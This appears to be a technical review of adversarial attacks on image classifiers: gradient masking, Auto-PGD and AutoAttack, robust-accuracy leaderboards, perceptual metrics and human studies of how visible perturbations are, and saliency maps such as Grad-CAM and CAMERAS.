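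Athalye and colleagues tried these techniques on nine defences from a leading 2018 machine learning conference, all presented as able to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke one of these partially and the other six completely, leaving the six with accuracies of at most 9%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training showed no sign of masking and kept an accuracy of 47%.

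The same paper lists five warning signs of gradient masking:

- A single-step attack such as FGSM beats an iterative one.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds perturbations that gradient-based attacks miss.
- A larger ε does not raise the success rate.

Each of these should be impossible if the white-box attack works well. For instance, with no limit on the perturbation, the attacker could turn every image into the same grey square.

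A defence called k-Winners-Take-All shows the second sign. Its creators reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In Croce and Hein's tests, improved versions of PGD lowered this to between 32% and 40%. Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes and keeps the ones that help, lowered it to 20.4%. The RobustBench leaderboard lists 7.4%, obtained with 30 restarts of Square Attack and one restart of a gradient attack.

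A model that shows none of the signs may still be masking its gradients. Researchers came to treat the list of signs as a sufficient test, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that it is not conclusive for defences based on random noise.

### Auto-PGD and AutoAttack

Croce and Hein responded with a version of PGD that sets its own step size, a loss that ignores the scale of the logits, and a fixed set of four attacks. Their version of PGD, Auto-PGD, needs only a total number of steps, N:

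1. Begin with a step size of 2ε.
2. Compute an ordinary PGD step. Add 75% of that change and 25% of the previous step's change to the image, and project the result.
3. Record the image with the highest loss so far.
4. At each checkpoint, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the last checkpoint left the step size alone and the highest loss has not improved since.
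5. After halving, return to the recorded image and continue from there.

The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. Each later gap is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6% of the steps. For N = 100, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At ε = 8/255, the first steps are 16/255, large enough to move a pixel value across the whole ball. If the attack halves the step at all eight checkpoints, its final steps are about 0.06/255. The search thus moves from broad exploration to fine adjustment, and a run that is still making progress keeps its large steps for longer.

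The new loss is the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

DLR(x, y) = −(Z_y − max_{i≠y} Z_i) / (Z_(1) − Z_(3))

Z_(1) and Z_(3) are the highest and third-highest logits. The numerator compares the true class's logit with the highest logit among the other classes, so the loss is positive only when the model is wrong. Dividing by the denominator cancels the scale of the logits. For the dog photograph the loss is −(4 − 2)/(4 − 0) = −0.5, and multiplying every logit by 100 leaves it at −0.5. For the perturbed photograph, with logits of 2.5, 3 and 0, the loss is 0.17.

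This loss suits an attacker who only wants an error. It does not favor confident errors, because it ignores the scale of the logits, on which confidence depends. Once the model is wrong, the loss can even rise because a third class catches up with the leading one, which lowers the fooling confidence. An attack that aims for 99.99% fooling confidence needs a loss such as targeted cross-entropy.

Changing the loss strengthened the attack more than changing the step rule did. Croce and Hein compared the attacks on 43 defended models. With cross-entropy loss, average robust accuracy was 54.8% under the most successful plain PGD setting and 54.0% under Auto-PGD. It fell to 48.5% when Auto-PGD used the DLR loss.

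AutoAttack combines four attacks: Auto-PGD with cross-entropy; Auto-PGD with a targeted DLR loss, aimed in turn at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes; FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction; and Square Attack. An image counts towards a model's robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail. The table shows the robust accuracy of four CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255 or the almost identical 0.031. The last row is a 2020 defence by Pang and colleagues.

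| Model | Clean accuracy | Reported by its creators | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.3% | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.3% | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.5% | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |

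On Mądry and colleagues' model, all the gradient-based attacks give nearly the same result, as their conjecture predicts. On the model in the last row, the defence looks almost perfect even under an improved PGD with cross-entropy, but every image has a perturbation in the ball that fools the model.

AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 models. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was only 0.03 points higher, and the original paper had used 180 restarts of 200 steps each. Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and better attacks may exist.

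### A loss closer to the attacker's aim

Even with healthy gradients, a higher cross-entropy loss does not always bring the attacker closer to a misclassification. Suppose one perturbation of the dog photograph gives probabilities of 35% for dog, 33% for cat and 32% for airplane, and another gives 45%, 54% and 1%. The first has the higher loss, 1.05 against 0.80, because it gives dog a lower probability. Untargeted PGD maximizes this loss, so it favors the first perturbation even though only the second changes the model's prediction from dog to cat.

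Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, replace the loss with the probability margin, the difference between the most probable wrong class m and the true class:

L_PM = F_m − F_y

This is −0.02 for the first perturbation and 0.09 for the second, so it ranks them correctly. Its gradient is

∇ₓL_PM = F_y ∇ₓL(x, y) − F_m ∇ₓL(x, m)

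The first term is the untargeted direction, away from the true class, and the second is the targeted direction, toward the highest-scoring wrong class. Their weights change during the attack. On the clean dog photograph they are 0.87 and 0.12, so the attack mostly pushes away from "dog". Near the point where the prediction changes, they are about equal.

Their Probability Margin Attack takes 100 steps. For the first 25 it uses only one term of the loss, either raising F_m or lowering F_y, and then it uses the full margin. The step size starts at 2ε in each stage and falls along a cosine curve toward zero. The table gives robust accuracies for three strong models, with ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The first three columns of results come from 100 steps of plain PGD with different losses.

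| Model | Cross-entropy | DLR | Probability margin | Full Probability Margin Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 73.60% | 71.61% | 71.34% | 70.67% | 70.70% |
| CIFAR-10, mixture of two networks | 74.96% | 69.55% | 69.49% | 68.43% | 68.06% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 59.47% | 59.80% | 57.97% | 57.35% | 57.26% |

The full attack came close to AutoAttack on all 29 models that Xie and colleagues tested, in about 3% of the running time. Combined with targeted Auto-PGD, it was slightly stronger than AutoAttack on every model and took a quarter of the time. However, the full attack does not solve the problem of very large logits. With the example logits of 400, 200 and 0, both terms of the gradient round to zero, as they do for cross-entropy. The tested models are well-behaved leaderboard entries, so the DLR loss remains the safer choice for an unfamiliar defence.

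Xie and colleagues' results also indicate how reliable PGD is on such models. They ran 17 attacks on each of ten leading CIFAR-10 models and counted an image as safe only if every attack failed. 100 steps of plain PGD with cross-entropy overstated robust accuracy by roughly two to three points for nine of the models, and by eight points for the mixture of two networks. Auto-PGD with the same loss lowered plain PGD's estimates by at most 0.4 points. Mądry and colleagues were thus nearly right that PGD finds perturbations with close to the highest cross-entropy loss, but on a few percent of images those perturbations leave the prediction unchanged while others in the ball change it.

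### The best robust accuracy today

On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard at ε = 8/255, the highest robust accuracy that further attacks have not lowered is 73.71%, measured with AutoAttack. The model is a WideResNet-94-16 from 2024, trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. Its clean accuracy is 93.68%, so the attacks still succeed on about a fifth of the images it classifies correctly. Mądry and colleagues' model now ranks 79th.

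Gradient masking can still make AutoAttack overestimate a model's robust accuracy by two to three points. MeanSparse is an operator added to a trained network to flatten small variations in its internal features. With it, the same WideResNet scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would rank it first. But flattening also removes gradient information, and combining Auto-PGD with BPDA lowered the score to 73.10%, below that of the network without MeanSparse. A second MeanSparse model fell from 72.08% to 68.94%.

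The ranking has been stable. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the 2024 WideResNet first, and according to Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Outside the leaderboard, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a higher CIFAR-10 figure, 76.63% at ε = 8/255, for a randomised defence trained without adversarial examples. The evaluation used the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, with each gradient averaged over 20 draws. That protocol differs from the leaderboard's, and earlier randomised defences have done badly under new attacks. Croce and Hein lowered the reported accuracy by more than ten points in seven of nine such cases, once from 47.6% to 9.9%.

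ImageNet is harder, and researchers usually test models on it at the smaller limit of 4/255. The top RobustBench entry in Bunzel's survey has 62.12% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 78.80% clean accuracy. It also uses MeanSparse, so its true robust accuracy may be lower. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% robust accuracy under ℓ∞ AutoAttack for a billion-parameter network trained on a billion images.

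These models' resistance comes with lower accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared the models on RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks of the same or similar architecture and found that the robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points for ImageNet.

### Leaving salient pixels alone during training

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, try to reduce this cost with a saliency map. Their premise is that adversarial training teaches a model to ignore fragile but useful details, and that many of these details lie in the parts of the image that matter most. They therefore run PGD as usual during training, then set the perturbation to zero wherever a map marks the pixel value as salient:

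δ′ = δ · (1 − M)

The mask M is 1 for salient values and 0 elsewhere. For CIFAR-10, M was computed from the gradients of another adversarially trained network and marks the smallest set of values that accounts for half of the total gradient magnitude. Training used ε = 8/255, and testing used AutoAttack, which could change any pixel.

| CIFAR-10 network and training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
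|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard adversarial training | 74.4% | 68.3% | 62.1% | 49.6% | 28.4% |
| ResNet-18, salient pixels spared | 82.3% | 77.7% | 72.4% | 60.2% | 35.1% |
| WideResNet, standard adversarial training | 83.9% | 80.1% | 76.0% | 66.3% | 45.5% |
| WideResNet, salient pixels spared | 86.1% | 81.3% | 75.7% | 63.0% | 36.5% |

The smaller network improved at every limit. The larger one gained about two points on clean images but lost nine at 8/255, so the title's claim of better robust accuracy holds only for some networks and limits. On CIFAR-100, both networks gained clean accuracy but lost three to four points at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka consider the small limits more important because people seldom notice such perturbations. The 330 people they surveyed noticed the perturbation in more than 80% of the images at 8/255 but in almost none at 1/255.

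The ResNet-18 result does not show that salient pixels are the right ones to perturb less. A rival method that instead allows less change outside the important regions reached almost the same accuracy on that network, with 80.0% on clean images and 34.9% at 8/255. Both methods weaken the training attack, and that alone might help a small network that trains poorly against full-strength PGD.

On photographs of 200 bird species, the source of the map made a clear difference. With standard adversarial training, a ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 34.6% and a robust accuracy of 4.6% at 8/255. Sparing the pixels chosen by a network's gradients gave 57.2% and 1.6%, while sparing human-drawn outlines of the birds gave 52.3% and 5.0%. The gradient maps often included surroundings such as a hummingbird feeder, which helps predict the species but is not part of the bird.

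## Why can two perturbations of the same size look so different?

A norm measures how much the pixel values change, but what a person notices also depends on where the changes fall, how they are arranged and which colours they affect. Perceptual metrics, formulas meant to predict how different two images look, account for some of this. Their results still differ from human judgements and from each other often enough that a claim about visibility needs a test with human viewers.

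### What does a norm leave out?

If an attacker brightens every value of a photograph by 8/255, the picture looks slightly lighter. If the attacker instead brightens a random half of the values and darkens the rest, all by the same 8/255, the picture looks grainy. Apart from clipping, the two perturbations have the same ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ size, because these measures don't depend on the sign or position of each change.

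*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) measured how much such differences matter. Online participants looked at a photograph and strengthened a perturbation step by step until they could just notice it. The results cover the 42 of 68 participants who passed the attention checks. The table gives the median change at which they noticed each perturbation, in levels on the 0–255 scale.

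| Photograph | Values changed | Just noticeable at |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 288 red values, scattered at random | 62 |
| Cat | 288 red values around the eyes | 37 |
| Panda | 288 red values, scattered at random | 57.5 |
| Panda | all three colours of 96 scattered pixels | 31 |
| Panda | every value in a central square of 101 × 101 pixels | 6 |
| Panda | every value in the image | 9.5 |

The first four perturbations each change 288 values by equal amounts, so at any given level they are the same size under every ℓp norm computed over individual values. These norms therefore can't explain why people noticed changes around the cat's eyes much sooner than scattered ones, and changes to all three colours sooner than changes to red alone. In the last two rows, the perturbation that changes more values was harder to see. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square made it easier to notice.

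The pattern of the noise matters just as much. On a photograph of a macaw, PGD noise became noticeable at a median ℓ2 length of 1,049. A perturbation that shifted every value toward the middle of the range, which mainly lowers contrast, reached 4,402 before people noticed it. Across the image's 268,203 values, these lengths correspond to typical changes of about 2 and 8.5 levels per value.

### Why does texture hide noise?

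Visual masking occurs when one pattern makes another in the same place harder to see. In a clear sky, neighbouring pixels may differ by only one or two levels, so noise of 8 levels is the strongest pattern there. In gravel, neighbouring pixels may differ by 50 levels, so the same noise only slightly alters an already irregular pattern. Masking is strongest when the noise and the texture have a similar scale and orientation, so fine noise is harder to see in grass than in the broad folds of a curtain.

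Plain PGD with the ℓ∞ norm doesn't account for masking, because its sign step changes sky and gravel by the same amount. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues, 2019) exploits masking by placing perturbations in visually complex regions, and its user study found significant evidence that this concealed them.

Enhanced PGD instead chooses pixels by how much the model relies on them. Those pixels may lie on fur, which masks noise well, or on a smooth area, which does not. They may also lie on an animal's eyes, where Sen and colleagues' participants were quick to notice changes. Concentrating a perturbation on salient pixels could therefore make it more or less visible, depending on the image.

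### What do perceptual metrics measure?

The simplest of the common metrics is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For pixel values between 0 and 1, it is

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE), where MSE = (1/n) Σ_i δ_i²

Here n is the number of values, and PSNR is in decibels. A higher PSNR means a smaller change, and halving every change adds about 6 decibels. Since the mean squared error (MSE) is the squared ℓ2 norm divided by n, PSNR is the ℓ2 norm on another scale and captures nothing that the ℓ2 norm misses.

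The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images, for example 7 × 7 pixels, and averages the results. For a window x of the original and the matching window x′ of the attacked image,

SSIM = [(2μμ′ + C₁) / (μ² + μ′² + C₁)] · [(2σσ′ + C₂) / (σ² + σ′² + C₂)] · [(s + C₃) / (σσ′ + C₃)]

where μ and μ′ are the windows' mean values, σ and σ′ their standard deviations, and s the covariance between them. The three factors compare brightness, contrast and pattern. The constants, usually C₁ = 0.0001, C₂ = 0.0009 and C₃ = C₂/2 for values between 0 and 1, prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1.

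Unlike PSNR, SSIM reflects masking to some extent. The table applies both formulas to a window with a mean value of 0.5, in which every value changes by 8/255. For the noise, the calculation assumes that the changes average to zero and are unrelated to the original pattern.

| Change | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform brightening | 30.1 dB | 0.998 |
| Noise on a textured window (σ = 0.15) | 30.1 dB | 0.98 |
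| Noise on a perfectly smooth window (σ = 0) | 30.1 dB | 0.48 |

SSIM has other weaknesses. It compares pixels position by position, so it penalises small movements that hardly affect how a picture looks. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) give the example of a slightly rotated and shifted picture of a horse, whose SSIM with the original is only 0.36. They also swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig in a photograph. The altered picture scored 0.95 against the original, while a copy with random noise scored 0.87. Many implementations also convert images to greyscale first and so ignore changes that affect only colour.

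SSIM is averaged over windows, so a small, conspicuous defect may barely lower the score. If 5% of the windows score 0.48 and the rest are untouched, the image scores 0.97. An attack that confines its changes to a small region therefore tends to get a high SSIM, even if those changes are easy to see.

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) compares what a neural network computes from the two images instead of comparing their pixels:

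1. Pass both images through a network trained to recognise objects, such as AlexNet or VGG, and record its internal features at several layers.
2. At each position in each layer, scale the two lists of features to length 1 and subtract one from the other.
3. Weight and square the differences, average them over all positions, and add up the layers.

The weights come from experiments in which people saw an original image patch and two distorted versions of it, then chose the version that looked closer to the original. Identical images score 0, and higher scores mean a greater difference.

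Deep Image Structure and Texture Similarity (DISTS) also uses features from a VGG network. For each feature, it compares the two images' averages over the whole image, which describe texture, and computes the covariance between their feature values, which describes structure. Its formulas resemble SSIM's, and its weights were tuned to match human quality ratings and to score two samples of the same texture as similar. Replacing one patch of grass with another therefore has little effect on the DISTS score, although it changes nearly every pixel in the patch. Because DISTS pools each feature over the whole image, a small local defect may also have little effect.

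LPIPS and DISTS rely on neural networks, so they can respond strongly to changes that people barely notice, and adversarial perturbations are designed to produce such changes. Sen and colleagues tested a simpler network-based distance, the ℓ2 distance between the final features of Inception v3. For the macaw photograph, scattered red changes that people could just notice had a median distance of 1.8, while just-noticeable PGD noise had a median of 13.6. Inception v3 was also the network under attack, so this is an extreme case, and a metric built on a different network should react less. A metric can also understate how visible a perturbation is, because an attack that optimises the metric can improve its score without becoming harder to see.

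An attack can also score well on one metric and poorly on another. For the attacked images in *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, the average SSIM is 0.63 and the average LPIPS is 0.24 at ε = 16/255. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports about the same LPIPS for one of its attacks but an SSIM of about 0.96. A second attack in that paper, with the same limit, has a similar SSIM but an LPIPS of about 0.38. The image sets differ, so the scores are not strictly comparable across the two papers, but neither metric can substitute for the other. *RAID* presents its scores only as measures of distortion and does not describe any of its perturbations as imperceptible.

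*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke et al., 2025) compared 15 metrics, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS but not DISTS, with human ratings of images from six attacks. It used rank correlation, which is 1 if a metric orders the images exactly as people do and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The best metric reached 0.46 for one attack, but no metric exceeded 0.27 for the other five. These attacks recolour or redraw parts of an image instead of adding noise within an epsilon ball, so the metrics may do better on PGD.

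### Can people see the change?

Human studies of attacks measure three different things, and an image can pass one test and fail another. Viewers who have the original picture can look for any difference, while those without it can only judge whether the picture looks unnatural. Viewers asked to name the object may answer correctly despite obvious noise. *Hide and Seek* (2022) separates such judgments: some participants decide whether two images look identical, while others decide whether an image looks suspicious, with or without a clean copy beside it.

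Even at the same ℓ∞ limit, detection rates vary widely. Redgrave and Czajka showed 330 participants examples of clean and perturbed images, then asked them to judge ten bird photographs, each in one clean and four perturbed versions, one image at a time. Participants recognised most of the perturbed images at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers looking at faces did no better than chance at 4/255 and picked out the perturbed image 60.8% of the time at 8/255. The studies used different attacks, pictures and tasks, so a limit of 8/255 does not correspond to a single level of visibility.

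*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the attack. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all with a limit of 16 levels. The researchers told them that half were perturbed and asked them to choose the 20 that looked most perturbed. They chose 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and only about 30% from each of the remaining two. Because everyone had to choose half of the images, these figures show which attacks were more visible, but not how often a viewer would notice them unprompted.

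The same paper compared images from one of the two less visible attacks with clean images. Participants correctly labelled 42% of the attacked images as perturbed at a limit of 16 levels and 27.4% at 8 levels. They also mistook more of the clean images for perturbed ones at 8 levels, which suggests that some of their correct answers were guesses.

The answers participants can choose from also affect the result. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning compared clean images with images containing an adversarial patch, a perturbation confined to one area. They identified the attacked image in 94.5% of pairs for an ordinary PGD patch and 4.2% for a patch whose position and colours were chosen with visibility in mind. Participants could answer that both images looked clean. If they had been forced to choose one, guessing would have given about 50%.

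Viewing conditions matter too. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six election-security experts examined physical versions of attacked images and set the highest acceptable noise level by majority vote. Their limit for ℓ∞ was 16/255, four times the limit at which Redgrave and Czajka's participants already recognised most of the perturbed images on a screen. Their limits were 2 for ℓ2 and 20 for ℓ1.

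### Does the image look unnatural?

Outside a laboratory, people seldom have the original to compare with, as *Phase-dependent asymmetry of pattern masking in natural images* points out about visual detection in general, so the relevant test for many attacks is whether the image looks natural on its own. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020) asked 130 people to judge single images in this way. They called PGD images with a limit of 16 levels "natural and realistic" 77.3% of the time, compared with 19.0% for images with a conspicuous adversarial patch. The study compared three attacks with each other, so we would need the rate for untouched photographs to know how much of the remaining 22.7% was due to the noise.

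Fazlija and colleagues included that baseline. In their study, 346 people each rated 50 real and 50 attacked photographs on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), usually without seeing both versions of the same picture. The attacks had to fool an adversarially trained network, which may have required larger changes than fooling an ordinary one.

An attack counted as imperceptible if the average ratings of its images and the real ones differed by no more than 0.2 points. None of the six attacks met this threshold, although earlier work had presented such attacks as imperceptible. The smallest difference was 1.1 points, for an attack that fooled the network on only 8% of images. The most successful attack fooled the network on 92% of images and received the worst rating from people.

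The statistical test matters as much as the ratings. Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, which assumes that the difference is larger than 0.2 unless the data rule this out in both directions. Under this test, a small study with inconclusive data cannot establish that an attack is imperceptible. A conventional test looks for evidence of a difference, and a small study can easily find none because it has too few participants.

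### Does the true label survive?

A perturbation may also change what the picture shows. If an attacked photograph of a cat looks like a dog to people as well, the model is hardly wrong to answer "dog". Goodfellow showed that a handwritten digit from another class can be closer to an image, under all of the ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, than a noisy copy of that image is.

Sharif and colleagues tested whether changes of similar size can preserve an image's label in some cases and destroy it in others. They asked 399 participants to identify the object or digit in small images from ten options. Some participants saw unaltered images, others saw attacks meant to fool only the network, and others saw attacks meant to mislead people as well.

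| Images and size of change | Unaltered | Fools only the network | Misleads people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, under 5% of pixels on average (ℓ0) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 = 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ = 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages are the participants' average accuracy. A researcher edited the misleading digits by hand, which explains why they worked so well. For the ℓ∞ test, both sets of attacks came from PGD with the same limit. The only difference was that Sharif and colleagues adjusted the image after each gradient step, raising SSIM in one set and lowering it in the other. Accuracy was 79% on one set and 36% on the other, so SSIM does carry information about what people see, even though it ranks many images badly. Both tests used larger limits than usual. The ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 is more than three times the usual 8/255, and the ℓ2 limit of 6 is twelve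 times the usual 0.5.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that perturbations of size 8/255 can also leave people unable to recognise an image's original class. They trained the network that leads the CIFAR-10 leaderboard and examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that it misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and the AI model GPT-4 labelled each attacked image. The people's average accuracy was about 64%, which was about 25% lower than on the clean versions of the same images.

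The team classed an image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one rater did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of these, most raters made the same mistake as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

If people labeled all the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%. This assumption is generous, and three raters from the research team are a small and unrepresentative sample. Still, the result means that part of the remaining gap in measured robustness comes from images whose labels are no longer right. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

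Two perturbations with the same ε and the same target class can look entirely different because they came from different networks. When an attacker pushes a photograph of a bird toward "ship" on an ordinarily trained network, the perturbation looks like noise, and the bird remains recognisable. On an adversarially trained network, the perturbation gradually begins to look like a ship as it grows.

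### What evidence does "less visible" need?

The claim that one attack is less visible than another is weaker than the claim that it is invisible, but it needs a fair comparison. Both attacks should use the same images, model and ε, and reach the same success rate. For enhanced PGD, they should also reach the same fooling confidence, since an attack that stops at 60% may need less change than one that continues to 99.99%. The images should be a random sample. Fazlija and colleagues found the changes more prominent in their own images than in the original papers' examples, and suggest that selective choice of examples may be one reason.

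People should then judge the images without knowing which attack produced them, with clean images mixed in. If they flag 40% of the attacked images and 35% of the clean ones, the attack accounts for about five percentage points. Viewing conditions should also be the same for everyone. In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), for instance, each image appears for two seconds on the same monitor before participants rate its artefacts.

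A study of whether people can still recognize the original class in a perturbed image needs slightly different controls. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) adds a "Cannot tell" button so that lucky guesses do not count as recognition, and includes images with random noise to separate the attack's effect from that of noise in general.

Testing one attack with 50 people is not especially expensive. Fazlija and colleagues put the cost at about £215. Perceptual metrics remain useful for screening many images quickly, and agreement between several of them is better evidence than a single score. But metrics alone can show only that the measured distortion is lower.

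## How does a saliency map show which pixels a model relies on?

A saliency map scores each pixel for one class, usually the one the model predicts. The simplest map is a gradient, much like the one PGD computes. Grad-CAM and CAMERAS combine gradients with the network's internal activations, so their maps locate the object in a picture better. But an attacker needs the pixels that would change the prediction, and these may lie elsewhere.

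### Gradient maps

The plain gradient map is the gradient of one class's logit with respect to the input, ∇ₓZ_c(x). PGD instead uses the gradient of the loss, which depends on the logits of all classes. A colour pixel has three gradient entries, and researchers commonly use the largest absolute value as the pixel's score.

This score measures how much the logit would change if the pixel changed slightly, not how much the pixel contributes to the logit now. Suppose a model computes Z = 3x₁ + x₂ for an image with pixel values x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.9. The gradient map is (3, 1), so the first pixel gets the higher score, although the whole logit of 0.9 comes from the second. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values gives the contributions, 0 and 0.9.

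Gradient maps are also noisy in deep networks. *Poly-cam* (Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, 2024) describes them as having many scattered peaks, which make it hard to see what the model relies on.

### Grad-CAM step by step

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) avoided much of this noise by working with a deep layer of the network instead of the pixels. Each filter in a convolutional layer produces an activation map, a grid of numbers that shows how strongly a feature appears at each position. Features in early layers are simple and much the same for every class, while those in the last convolutional layer can correspond to parts of objects. In ResNet-50, this last layer produces 2,048 activation maps of 7 × 7 positions.

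For a class c, Grad-CAM works as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and record the last convolutional layer's activation maps, A_1, A_2 and so on.
2. Compute the gradient of the logit Z_c with respect to every position in every activation map.
3. Average each map's gradient over all its m × n positions. This gives one weight per map.
4. Multiply each activation map by its weight and add up the results.
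5. Replace negative values with zero, an operation called ReLU.
6. Enlarge the result to the size of the image by interpolation, and scale it to the range from 0 to 1.

In symbols, the weights and the map before enlargement are

w_k = (1/mn) Σ_i Σ_j ∂Z_c/∂A_k(i, j)

S = ReLU(Σ_k w_k A_k)

*CAMERAS* prints the first factor as 1/(m + n), which would divide by 14 instead of 49 for a 7 × 7 map. This does not change the final map, because it multiplies every weight by the same number and the scaling in step 6 cancels it.

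Selvaraju and colleagues apply ReLU because negative values probably belong to other classes. Without it, their maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class and located objects less accurately.

The averaging in step 3 discards where in the map the gradient is large. The table shows a made-up layer with two activation maps of 2 × 2 positions. The gradients average 0.2 over the first map and −0.1 over the second. The last two columns give the scaled scores from Grad-CAM and from multiplying each activation by its own gradient.

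| Position | A₁ | Gradient of A₁ | A₂ | Gradient of A₂ | Grad-CAM | Own gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Top right | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 3 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The logit is twice as sensitive to the first feature at the top left as at the bottom left. Grad-CAM does not account for this difference, so it gives the bottom left twice the score it would get from the gradient at that position.

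### How fine can the map be?

A 7 × 7 map has 49 values for the 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, so each value covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels. Interpolation supplies the other 99.9% of the finished map. An animal's eye 10 pixels wide fills about a tenth of one square, so Grad-CAM cannot separate it from the fur around it.

*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) measured this limit on brain scans with an 8 × 8 map. Pituitary tumours covered 0.9 of a square on average, and the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the tumour in only 1.3% of scans. For meningiomas, which covered about three squares, the figure was 46.9%. Gliomas covered about two and a half squares, but the figure was only 9.4%, so size was not the only factor. The researchers suggest that the classifier may recognise gliomas partly by changes in the surrounding tissue.

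### The CAMERAS map

CAMERAS obtains a finer map from the same layer by enlarging the image. A convolutional network can process larger images than it was trained on, and its activation maps grow in proportion. At about 1,000 pixels a side, ResNet-50's last convolutional layer gives maps of roughly 32 × 32 positions, each covering about 7 × 7 pixels of the original image. The algorithm has six steps:

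1. Classify the image at its original size and note the predicted class.
2. Enlarge the image in seven steps, up to about 1,000 pixels a side.
3. Classify the image again at each size, and skip any size at which the prediction changes.
4. At the remaining sizes, record the activation maps and the gradient at each of their positions, and resize both to 224 × 224.
5. Average the activations over all these sizes, and average the gradients separately.
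6. Multiply the two averages position by position, add up the results for all the activation maps, apply ReLU and scale the values to the range from 0 to 1.

With Ā_k and W̄_k for the average activations and gradients, and ⊙ for multiplication position by position, the map is

Ψ = scale(ReLU(Σ_k W̄_k ⊙ Ā_k))

CAMERAS keeps a separate gradient for every position. Jalwana and colleagues argue that doing this at a single image size gives misleading maps, because a small change in an activation can greatly change its gradient. They say averaging over several sizes reduces the problem. The problem may be less serious than they suggest, because an earlier method, HiResCAM, multiplies activations by their own gradients at a single size and still did better than Grad-CAM in tests by Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues. The highest point of HiResCAM's map fell inside the tumour in 25.4% of scans, compared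 with 19.9% for Grad-CAM.

The number of enlargement steps has little effect on the map. When Jalwana and colleagues varied it from five to ten, the resulting maps differed on average by at most 15% of their size. Their method takes 0.44 seconds to compute a map for a ResNet on their graphics card, compared with 0.07 seconds for Grad-CAM and 35.8 seconds for Extremal Perturbations, which searches for the image region that best preserves the prediction.

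### Does the map find the object?

The main test in *CAMERAS* is the pointing game. For each class of object in a photograph, the researchers compute a map and check whether its highest point lies on an object of that class. The score is the percentage of maps that pass. The photographs come from VOC07 and COCO14, two standard collections with labelled objects.

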